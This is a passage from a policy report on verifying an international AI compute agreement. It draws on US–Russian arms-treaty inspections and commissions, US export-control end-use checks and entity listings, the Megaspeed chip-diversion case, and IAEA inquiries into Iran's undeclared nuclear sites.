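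Syria's case suggests that a trigger for questions would not be enough by itself. The OPCW's assessment team questioned the government for years without needing an accusation from another state, and the government still concealed its weapons. A trigger would have helped if it had led to surprise visits to the right sites, but nobody outside Syria had sensors there. Large data centers are easier to monitor than hidden chemical weapons, so a trigger is more promising for compute than it would have been for chemical weapons.

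A graduated arrangement is probably best. A mismatch on one test would automatically trigger a question to the state, which would take little effort from anyone. A mismatch on two independent tests, or a failure to answer, would trigger an inspection unless three-quarters of a broad council voted to stop it, as under the Convention. States would keep the right to request inspections for cases the sensors miss. The United States and China would have to give up the power to block inspections of their own sites, and perhaps neither would agree to that.

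## Data exchanges and compliance commissions in US–Russian arms treaties

Under their nuclear treaties, the United States and Russia sent declarations directly to each other, checked them with their own inspectors and satellites, and raised doubts in private commissions where each side had a delegation. They had no international inspectorate or council. This arrangement worked well for counting missiles, but much less well when a government was determined to deny something.

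### New START's declarations

New START was signed in 2010 and took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The American government explained the treaty's rules to the Senate in *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

Within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, each country gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types, locations and technical data. Receiving the database did not mean accepting it as accurate. Both countries then had to send a complete update every six months and report most individual changes within five days. For example, if a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, the missile and the silo both became "non-deployed", and the country had to report both changes by that deadline.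 The countries updated warhead numbers only every six months.

A country had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other could watch by satellite. The treaty also forbade both countries to interfere with each other's satellites or to use concealment that impeded verification, but it let them keep their normal covers and shelters at missile bases.

Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a number that its owner chose and could not later change. If a missile was in a sealed canister, the owner also had to put the number on the canister. The earlier START treaty of 1991 had required identifiers only for missiles on mobile launchers, according to the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*. Because every missile had a number, an inspector who found a missile at the wrong base could ask about that particular one.

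The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists separate START notices for a weapon lost in an accident and a weapon damaged beyond repair. A chip register would need similar entries for missing and broken chips.

By 7 April 2022, the two countries had exchanged 23,609 New START notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. That is nearly six a day over 11 years.

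### Checking a sample

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at other places, such as storage sites. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival in the country but usually named the base only after landing. The host then had an hour to stop moving missiles there. In an hour, the ten crews in the earlier data center example could remove only 20 of the 250 servers.

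At a missile base, the host told the inspectors in writing how many warheads were on each deployed missile before they chose one missile to check. The host therefore had to commit to a number for every missile without knowing which one they would examine.

One missile per visit is a small sample, but the chance of catching a cheat grows over time. Suppose a country has put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, and inspectors choose one at random on each of ten visits a year:

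chance of finding at least one in a year = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of finding at least one in five years = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Inspectors could ask their escorts to clarify anything that puzzled them, and the escorts had to help. If a question about an object or building remained open, the host had to photograph it on request, and each country kept a copy with the inspection report. The governments then had to decide how to interpret any ambiguity their inspectors had recorded.

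The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their annual inspections in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2018, they had carried out 252 between them, the maximum for seven years, the Arms Control Association reported.

### Four private commissions

When notices and inspections left a question open, either country could raise it in a joint commission:

| Commission | Treaty | What it could do | What it could not do |
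|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | consider compliance questions and ambiguous situations, exchange voluntary information, agree how to dismantle weapons | compel an answer or impose a ruling |
| Special Verification Commission | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | resolve compliance questions by agreement, agree measures to make the treaty work better | overrule either country |
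| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START, 1991 | the same, including technical changes to inspections and notices | change the countries' substantive rights or obligations |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START, 2010 | the same, and agree whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon | change substantive rights or obligations, or delay the deployment of a disputed weapon |

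The commissions could settle a matter only if both countries agreed. This often sufficed for technical problems. The START commission agreed on ways to confirm the size of submarine missiles and on notices for rescheduled activities, according to the US State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010). Under the ABM Treaty, the two countries dealt with most early American complaints by writing agreed statements on the disputed points, as *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) recounts. One of these statements clarified what counted as testing an air-defence system against ballistic missiles.

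New START's commission had to meet if either country asked, and at least twice a year unless both agreed otherwise. Its discussions were confidential, which made it easier for a government to correct a mistake without public embarrassment. The commission could change technical procedures without a new treaty, but changes to substantive obligations needed the US Senate's consent.

Officials who suspected deliberate cheating had little faith in this approach. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under President Reagan, called the Standing Consultative Commission a forum for ambiguities when "the problem is violations". But the administration had also weakened the commission. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily downplayed the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that public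 allegations of cheating made useful talks harder.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large inland radar could also help guide interceptors. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt, so a radar's legality could depend on its purpose.

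In July 1983, the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission told his Soviet counterpart that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government replied that it was for tracking space vehicles. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a classified American report rejected this explanation because the radar could not track space launches.

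The Soviet government kept to its explanation for six years. By December 1986, its arms control staff had acknowledged in private that the radar in Siberia contradicted the treaty, because its antenna faced inland. In public, Soviet officials countered by objecting to a new American radar at Fylingdales Moor in England. The objection had some merit, since England is not on the edge of American territory, but it did not explain the Siberian radar.

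In 1987, the Soviet Union let American visitors tour the unfinished radar site at Krasnoyarsk, though such tours of secret Soviet installations were almost unheard of (Los Angeles Times, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*). The visit did not settle the dispute, and a formal review of the ABM Treaty ended in August 1988 with the Soviets still refusing to dismantle the radar. The United States said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, and that it might declare a "material breach", which would give it legal grounds to end the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).

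As a compromise, President Mikhail Gorbachev proposed putting international staff in charge of the radar, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). Soviet officials also considered offering to dismantle its equipment if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. The United States insisted that the radar be demolished.

In September 1989, Gorbachev promised to take the radar down without conditions. The same month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state that it was an early-warning radar, built inland for convenience and to save money. In October, he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition began in 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*).

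The United States was therefore right about the violation but, if Shevardnadze's account was true, wrong to fear that the radar was part of a plan for a nationwide missile defence. A data center operator could likewise exceed a training limit because following the rules was expensive, without intending to build superintelligence.

The commission gave the United States a place to raise its complaint, but the dispute ended only after a political change. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, and the radar was an obstacle. The evidence was also unusually good, because the building was 30 storeys high and nobody could hide which way it faced. An AI training run leaves no comparably visible evidence for a rival to photograph.

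### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the United States privately told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a violation and made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied the accusation. The United States did not publicly disclose the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

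The United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission in November 2016, the commission's first in 13 years (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). Neither that meeting nor another in December 2017 settled anything. American officials said they had privately given Russia enough detail to identify the missile, but they limited what they published to protect intelligence sources. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging the accusation or Russia's denial.

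In November 2018, the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres and then from a mobile launcher at shorter ranges. The treaty allowed some long-range tests from fixed launchers if the missile was not meant for use on land. Each kind of test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that the treaty banned.

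Russian officials maintained that the missile could not fly further than 500 kilometres. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia could let American experts examine features of a missile that affect its range, such as the size of its fuel tanks. The two countries could agree on ways to conceal everything else. This was a sensible form of managed access, although the United States would still have had to trust that the missile it saw was the version Russia had deployed.

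In December 2018, the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty. Russia could either scrap the missile and its launcher or verifiably alter the system to keep it within the range limit, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018). In January 2019, Russia showed a launcher and a missile container to foreign officers and journalists and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, saying that a display could not prove the missile's range. Both countries suspended the treaty in February, and it ended on 2 August 2019 without either country changing its account.

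The Arms Control Association reported that Russia, in turn, accused the United States of violating the treaty through its missile defence and drone programmes. Russia's main concern was Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence site in Romania. Its launchers resembled the Mk-41 launchers on American ships, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the United States replied that the launchers in Romania could not fire Tomahawks, as visible differences from the ship launchers showed.

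Russia's concern looks more reasonable in light of a later American test. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher on land. The Pentagon said the launcher differed from those in Romania, so the test did not prove a violation. But the United States had asked Russia to accept its assurances about a launcher while rejecting Russia's assurances about a missile. Reciprocal inspections could have tested both claims, though the two governments never agreed on any.

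Both disputes lasted about six years. Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar because he wanted another treaty, but in 2019 neither government valued the INF Treaty enough to accept the other's terms. A commission can help settle a dispute only when the governments already want to settle it.

### How New START ended

Russia also disputed how the United States met New START's limits. The treaty let a country stop counting a launcher or bomber after converting it so that it could no longer carry the relevant nuclear weapons, provided the other country could confirm the result. Russia objected to the way the United States had converted some submarine launchers and B-52H bombers. In February 2018, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the number allowed, so it would have exceeded the limit if even one conversion did not count.

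The data exchange continued despite this disagreement but ended during the war in Ukraine. Both countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, using a clause that allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. Russia complained that its inspectors did not have equal access to American sites, and the United States replied that nothing prevented them from coming. In November, Russia also called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where they could have discussed the problem, according to the Arms Control Association.

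Russia suspended New START on 28 February 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid". The United States responded by withholding its own six-monthly data in March. In June, it stopped sending most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia complied again. Both countries continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

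The US State Department (2025) reported that it still could not certify Russian compliance at the end of 2024. Russia had allowed no inspections and attended no commission meetings since 2022.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article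 from Russian state media (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026), but that is still far from a new exchange of data.

### What would work for compute

Judging by past treaties, an agreement between only the United States and China would probably use the two countries' own inspectors. Nearly all the two-state treaties in the Uppsala database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied do this. That record shows what governments have accepted, but not which arrangement detects more violations.

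New START's system of identifiers would suit chips well. The country under inspection supplied the missile numbers, whereas a chip's manufacturer can often supply an independent list of serial numbers. This advantage is smaller for chips a country makes for itself, because its government could pressure the manufacturer.

Inspectors could also watch chips leave the factory. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A similar arrangement for AI chips would need help from Taiwan, which makes most of the leading ones.

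The rules that protect satellite monitoring would also be worth copying. In the Uppsala database, all ten clauses against interfering with another state's monitoring and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. A compute agreement could forbid states from disguising a data center's cooling equipment or power supply, with exceptions for ordinary security measures.

Frequent notices would be useful in an AI compute agreement, but six a day would be too few. A country with five million AI chips, 3% of which failed each year, would have about 410 failures a day to report, before counting sales or moves. States could report these in automated batches, and inspectors could check a sample. New START's infrequent sample inspections would work for the chips but not for training runs, which can start and finish between inspections.

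A confidential commission would also let American and Chinese officials correct a register, agree on how to count reinforcement learning, or discuss a suspicious site without revealing a company's plans to its competitors. The talks would need deadlines and written answers, because confidentiality also makes it easy for either side to repeat a bad explanation for years.

A bigger difference is that governments own their nuclear missiles and can order a base commander to let inspectors in, while companies own most AI chips, and their customers may be in other countries. Each government would need laws that open private data centers to foreign inspectors, as well as people who can understand the operators' records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

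AI also changes faster than missiles do. The same researchers estimate that its capabilities evolve over 6 to 24 months. A commission with New START's powers could update how inspectors measure utilisation, but lowering the limit on training would change the countries' obligations and probably need new domestic approval. The agreement should therefore specify in advance how far the commission may adjust each limit, and on what evidence.

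A neutral judge is the hardest thing to replace, and two rivals might never accept one. But they could let a neutral technical team count chips, examine hardware or re-run a declared job, and report the result to both governments. Such a team could have measured the fuel tanks of Russia's 9M729 missile and inspected the US launchers in Romania. Neither government would have had to accept the team's conclusions, but each would have found it harder to dismiss the other's complaint as propaganda.

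## Export-control checks and the Unverified List

Without any treaty, the United States already makes foreign companies account for sensitive American goods, including AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses the exports, and its rules still apply after the goods leave the country. A foreign buyer that cannot show what happened to one shipment may find it much harder to get another.

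### What happens in an end-use check

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) mentions two kinds. A pre-license check comes before the US government approves a sale, and might establish whether the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, officials ask to see what the buyer received. If a company had imported 250 AI servers, officials could compare the serial numbers with the export papers and ask for documents on any missing servers.

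BIS staff or other federal officials carry out the checks. They have no legal power to enter a building in another country, so they need the host government's consent and often its help with scheduling. In China, they depend on the Ministry of Commerce, which former BIS officials say has a history of obstructing checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*.

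A check can fail because nobody answers the phone or the company isn't at its stated address. The host government may ignore the request or delay the visit. Or the company may receive the officials but be unable to produce the goods or any evidence of what happened to them. The reason for the failure matters when judging the company, because a company that cannot produce its servers has failed to account for them, while one whose government never schedules the visit has had no chance to do so.

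### Two lists

BIS can put a company on the Unverified List if it cannot confirm the company's "bona fides", meaning its legitimacy and reliability as a user of controlled goods. BIS does not need to find wrongdoing. It explains that it may not have enough information to put the company on the stricter Entity List, which involves a judgment about the company's conduct or the risk it poses.

| | Unverified List | Entity List |
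|---|---|---|
| Ground | BIS could not complete a satisfactory check, for reasons outside the US government's control | reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so |
| Effect | no ban, but more paperwork and no license exceptions | exporters need a license for the goods that the entry specifies, and BIS may presume that it will refuse |
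| Who adds a company | BIS | a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, by majority vote |
| Who removes it | a senior BIS official, once the company demonstrates its bona fides | the same committee, by unanimous vote |

A license exception is a standing permission to ship certain controlled goods without applying for a license. Exporters cannot use one for a company on the Unverified List. If the goods need no license at all, the exporter must first obtain a signed statement from the company about the transaction, and must file electronic export data for every physical shipment.

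The commercial damage from a listing can be worse than the legal effect. In February 2022, BIS put two units of the Chinese drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics on the Unverified List, and the parent company's shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. BIS removed one of the units that October, after verifying its bona fides.

### Sixty days, then another sixty

On 7 October 2022, BIS set deadlines for the checks. If a check has not been completed within 60 days of the request, BIS moves to put the company on the Unverified List. If the host government continues to prevent the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. A company could therefore go from no listing to the Entity List in little more than four months, as the law firm Akin Gump points out in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. The second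 step is only partly automatic, because the committee still has to vote.

BIS also amended the grounds for adding companies to the Entity List. A company can now pose a "significant risk" because of circumstances "outside of its own control", including a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate.

The same day, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine. The additions included several universities and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading maker of memory chips. Seven of the nine removed had been on the list for only eight months, and the other two since April 2019. For organisations already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately.

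On 6 December, 60 days later, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said that China's Ministry of Commerce had become "more forthcoming" about checks. He would not discuss individual companies. He said that BIS had seen such a change of attitude before, so it was too early to know whether the policy had achieved its goal.

In mid-December, BIS removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after successful checks. It moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because the Russian government had prevented checks. BIS also put YMTC on the Entity List, but because it saw a risk that the company would pass controlled goods to Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese companies already on that list. YMTC's case is therefore weak evidence of whether the deadlines work.

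The Chinese removals are better evidence. The ministry allowed a couple of dozen checks within about ten weeks, after years of complaints about obstruction, and the threat of the Entity List probably contributed. However, BIS had announced sweeping restrictions on chip exports to China on 7 October, and the ministry may have been trying to limit the damage. The same threat failed in Russia. The United States had already cut off much of its technology trade with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, so the Russian government had little to gain by admitting inspectors.

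### Penalising a company for its government's refusal

The policy's defenders can argue that the risk is the same whoever blocked the visit, since nobody has seen the goods in either case. A license requirement is also a precaution about future sales, not a penalty for past conduct. And the policy gives a government a reason to cooperate, because its companies suffer if it refuses.

A private company, however, cannot order a ministry to schedule a visit, and it may not know that the ministry is the problem. Akin Gump notes that BIS listed 31 organisations without identifying which were listed because of government obstruction, so some could not tell whether to look for missing paperwork or lobby officials. Once a company is on the Entity List, a single department's objection can keep it there.

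The first listing seems defensible, because "unverified" accurately describes a company that nobody has managed to check. The second is much harder to justify. Another 60 days of silence from a ministry provides no new evidence about the company, yet it can put a university laboratory on the same list as suppliers to foreign militaries. A separate category for blocked checks, which a company would leave automatically after passing a check, would be fairer.

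A compute agreement could avoid most of this unfairness, because the state itself would have promised to give access and could face the consequences of breaking that promise. Its companies would still suffer if those consequences included losing chips.

### Conditions for selling chips to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now considers each application on its merits if the seller provides the required certifications as evidence. Otherwise, the presumption of refusal still applies.

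The seller must describe how the buyer screens its customers and protects the site. The seller must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. If the buyer rents out computing, the seller must verify that nobody will transfer the weights (parameters) of a model trained on the chips to a user not listed in the application without BIS's agreement. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. For each product, the seller may ship to China no more than half the computing capacity it has shipped to American customers.

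The list of remote users resembles the customer field that the MIRI draft's chip register lacks. But the seller learns about those users from the buyer, who may know only what its customers have said about themselves. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely by whatever methods it considers appropriate, though it would again need the Ministry of Commerce's permission to visit a data center in China. The laboratory test is more dependable because it takes place before the chips leave the United States, but it can only measure their speed.

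### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them abroad. BIS took the position in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and it covers foreign subsidiaries. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability,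 so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data center or across several linked ones, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100:

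989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At half their peak speed, 760 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. A Chinese customer could therefore stay below the American threshold and still complete a run that the MIRI draft would ban. The American rule has a narrower aim, which is to keep Chinese companies from training the most advanced models on American chips.

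Data centers, chip foundries and exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. This duty continues after the sale. For example, if a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license for the new use. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

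The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets a rebuttable presumption for chip manufacturers. A foundry must assume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-center chip unless there is specific evidence that it isn't. For example, a trusted packaging company could confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The 2026 rule removes some of the ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company has its headquarters. Missing evidence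 counts against the designer. This seems reasonable for a chip, because someone can count its transistors, but it would work less well for a training run that nobody recorded.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because it judges that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares shopping and video companies a lot of paperwork, but like other exemptions based on purpose, it is open to mislabelling. If a developer trained a language model under this label, a power sensor that detects training would not reveal the mislabelling, because recommender systems are trained too. Telling the two apart would require job logs or access to the models.

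The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the American export-control system, and action against the people and companies involved. Unlike the 60-day steps of 2022, these measures have no timetable, and BIS promises only to consider them, so a government cannot predict what would happen if it failed to act.

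### Megaspeed and the limits of a chip count

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Under a compute treaty, this discrepancy would be an anomaly, but the count alone could not show where the chips were.

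The American authorities were already investigating. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. The departments did not report what the agents found, and they referred only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

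Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. However, they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that understated her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

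Several reports suggest that chips reached China, but none is an official finding. An unnamed Indonesian official said police had searched a Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks, apparently never unpacked, with no AI chips in them. The official also said investigators believed much of the company's hardware had gone on to China (Soeriaatmadja, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). In late November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026).

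Manufacturers' records can help to trace such hardware, though perhaps only part of the way. After a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). That identifies the first destination, but not who moved the server afterwards.

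Confirming that every chip is in the right building would not show who uses it. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed, covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. They included a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, linked to an agreement to supply computing power to Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Under such an agreement, the customer uses the chips remotely while the hardware stays in an overseas data center. The records do not identify the final users, establish whether Chinese companies had remote access, or show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

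An inspector could therefore match all the serial numbers and still not know who had used the chips or what they had trained. Chinese use of the chips would not necessarily have been illegal at the time, either. BIS makes claims in the November rule about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

On 23 November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List over possible diversion. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) says BIS will probably refuse applications to sell to them. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. The listing requires only a significant risk, so it does not establish that any of the companies diverted chips.

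Seventeen months passed between the end-use check and the listing. The 2022 deadlines could not have shortened that delay, because they apply when a check does not take place, and Singapore had cooperated. Nvidia acted much faster by stopping its own sales. A compute agreement would need a deadline for resolving any questions that remain after a completed inspection.

### What a treaty could borrow

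The most useful part of the American system is its deadlines with known consequences. Syria's government could prolong its consultations with chemical weapons inspectors for years, whereas a Chinese company and its ministry knew in October 2022 when the next step would come. Two 60-day periods might be tolerable for a dispute over missing hardware, but a suspected training run would need deadlines of days rather than months.

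The neutral label is also worth copying, and resembles the IAEA Board's finding that it is "not able to verify" a state's material. The label would cause less resentment if it came off automatically once inspectors had completed a satisfactory check. The Entity List's unanimous vote for removal would be a poor model because it would let one rival keep a state under restrictions indefinitely, as a single permanent member of the Security Council could do to Iraq.

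The extra paperwork that comes with an unverified listing is a good temporary measure, because it can end without lasting damage if the company turns out to be honest. A compute agreement might similarly require prior approval for each chip delivery to an unverified site, while deliveries to the rest of the country continue as usual.

A treaty could not rely on the market power behind these measures. Companies answer BIS because they want American technology, and BIS can control goods abroad because so many contain it. The threat of losing access to that technology is weaker against a state that makes its own chips, and it would not work against the United States, which could not lose access to its own suppliers. China could try to apply pressure by restricting materials that American industry needs, such as rare earths, but two governments cutting off each other's supplies would look more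 like a trade war than verification.

Even a dominant supplier can only withhold future deliveries. The Entity List may prevent Megaspeed from buying more Nvidia chips, but it does not disable the chips Megaspeed already has or reveal where they are.

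## Judging whether an explanation is satisfactory

Once a state has answered, someone has to decide whether the answer is good enough to close the matter. Suppose the state with 2,000 missing H100s replies that the buyer returned them to the manufacturer as faulty. A satisfactory answer would pass five tests:

- It addresses the specific anomaly. A statement that the buyer "regularly returns faulty hardware" does not explain where these 2,000 chips went.
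- Others can check it, for example against the manufacturer's own records.
- It fits the physical evidence. If inspectors' cameras show no lorry leaving the building that week, the invoice is probably false.
- It arrives while the evidence that could confirm or contradict it still exists.
- It accounts for the facts better than a violation would. Faulty chips usually go back in small batches, so a single return of 2,000 working chips a day after the inspectorate's question would look more like concealment.

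How the inspectorate should treat an answer that fails these tests depends on how it fails. If the camera footage contradicts the invoice, the answer is false, which is also evidence about the state's honesty. If the papers cover only 1,400 chips, the answer is incomplete, and the inspectorate can accept that part and ask about the other 600. The hardest answer to judge is a true one that nobody can verify, such as the one about the bankrupt manufacturer, because it can look exactly like a careful lie. The inspectorate can then only ask whether an honest state would normally have better records and whether the state's other answers have proved accurate.

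### Iran's undeclared locations

The IAEA spent more than six years asking Iran about uranium at places Iran had never declared. In September 2018, public reports alleged that Iran had stored nuclear material at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran. The agency began watching the site by satellite, and from November it saw people scraping and landscaping the ground. In January 2019, it asked whether Iran had used or stored nuclear material there, and Iran said no. Inspectors took environmental samples the following month and found particles of processed uranium.

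That summer, the agency asked about three more places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused access to Varamin and Marivan in January 2020 but agreed to it that August, and inspectors found uranium particles at both. They did not sample Lavisan-Shian again, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

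The agency set out Iran's explanations, and its reasons for doubting them, in a comprehensive report of 31 May 2025:

| Location | Evidence | Iran's explanation | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | several kinds of uranium particle, some enriched to as much as 18% | a scrapyard that may have received old equipment from declared nuclear sites; later, sabotage | the particles lacked impurities common at the plant Iran named as the seller |
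| Varamin | particles of processed natural uranium | sabotage; later, a factory for sodium sulphate, an industrial salt | samples and satellite images did not support a sodium sulphate factory |
| Marivan | depleted uranium particles; signs of explosive tests in 2003 | another country's mining decades earlier left the particles; a bunker sheltered bomb-disposal crews | mining was a possible source, but crews at so large a site needed only distance, not a bunker |
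| Lavisan-Shian | signs that someone drilled a disc of uranium metal in 2003 | no undeclared nuclear material or activities | Iran did not answer the questions about the disc |

The scrapyard explanation failed, but it was a useful kind of answer because Iran named a plant whose uranium inspectors could compare with the particles from Turquzabad. Iran never explained why some of the particles had an altered mix of isotopes, unlike ordinary uranium ore.

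Another answer solved one problem but exposed a second. Between 1995 and 2000, Iran secretly made uranium metal at its Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory from imported material with a distinctive share of the isotope uranium-236. In 2022, at another plant, it dissolved 302.7 kilograms of leftover metal and waste from these experiments. Inspectors found less uranium-236 in the solution than they expected, which meant that it also contained uranium from another source. Iran replied that the tank had already held an unknown amount of uranium from earlier work.

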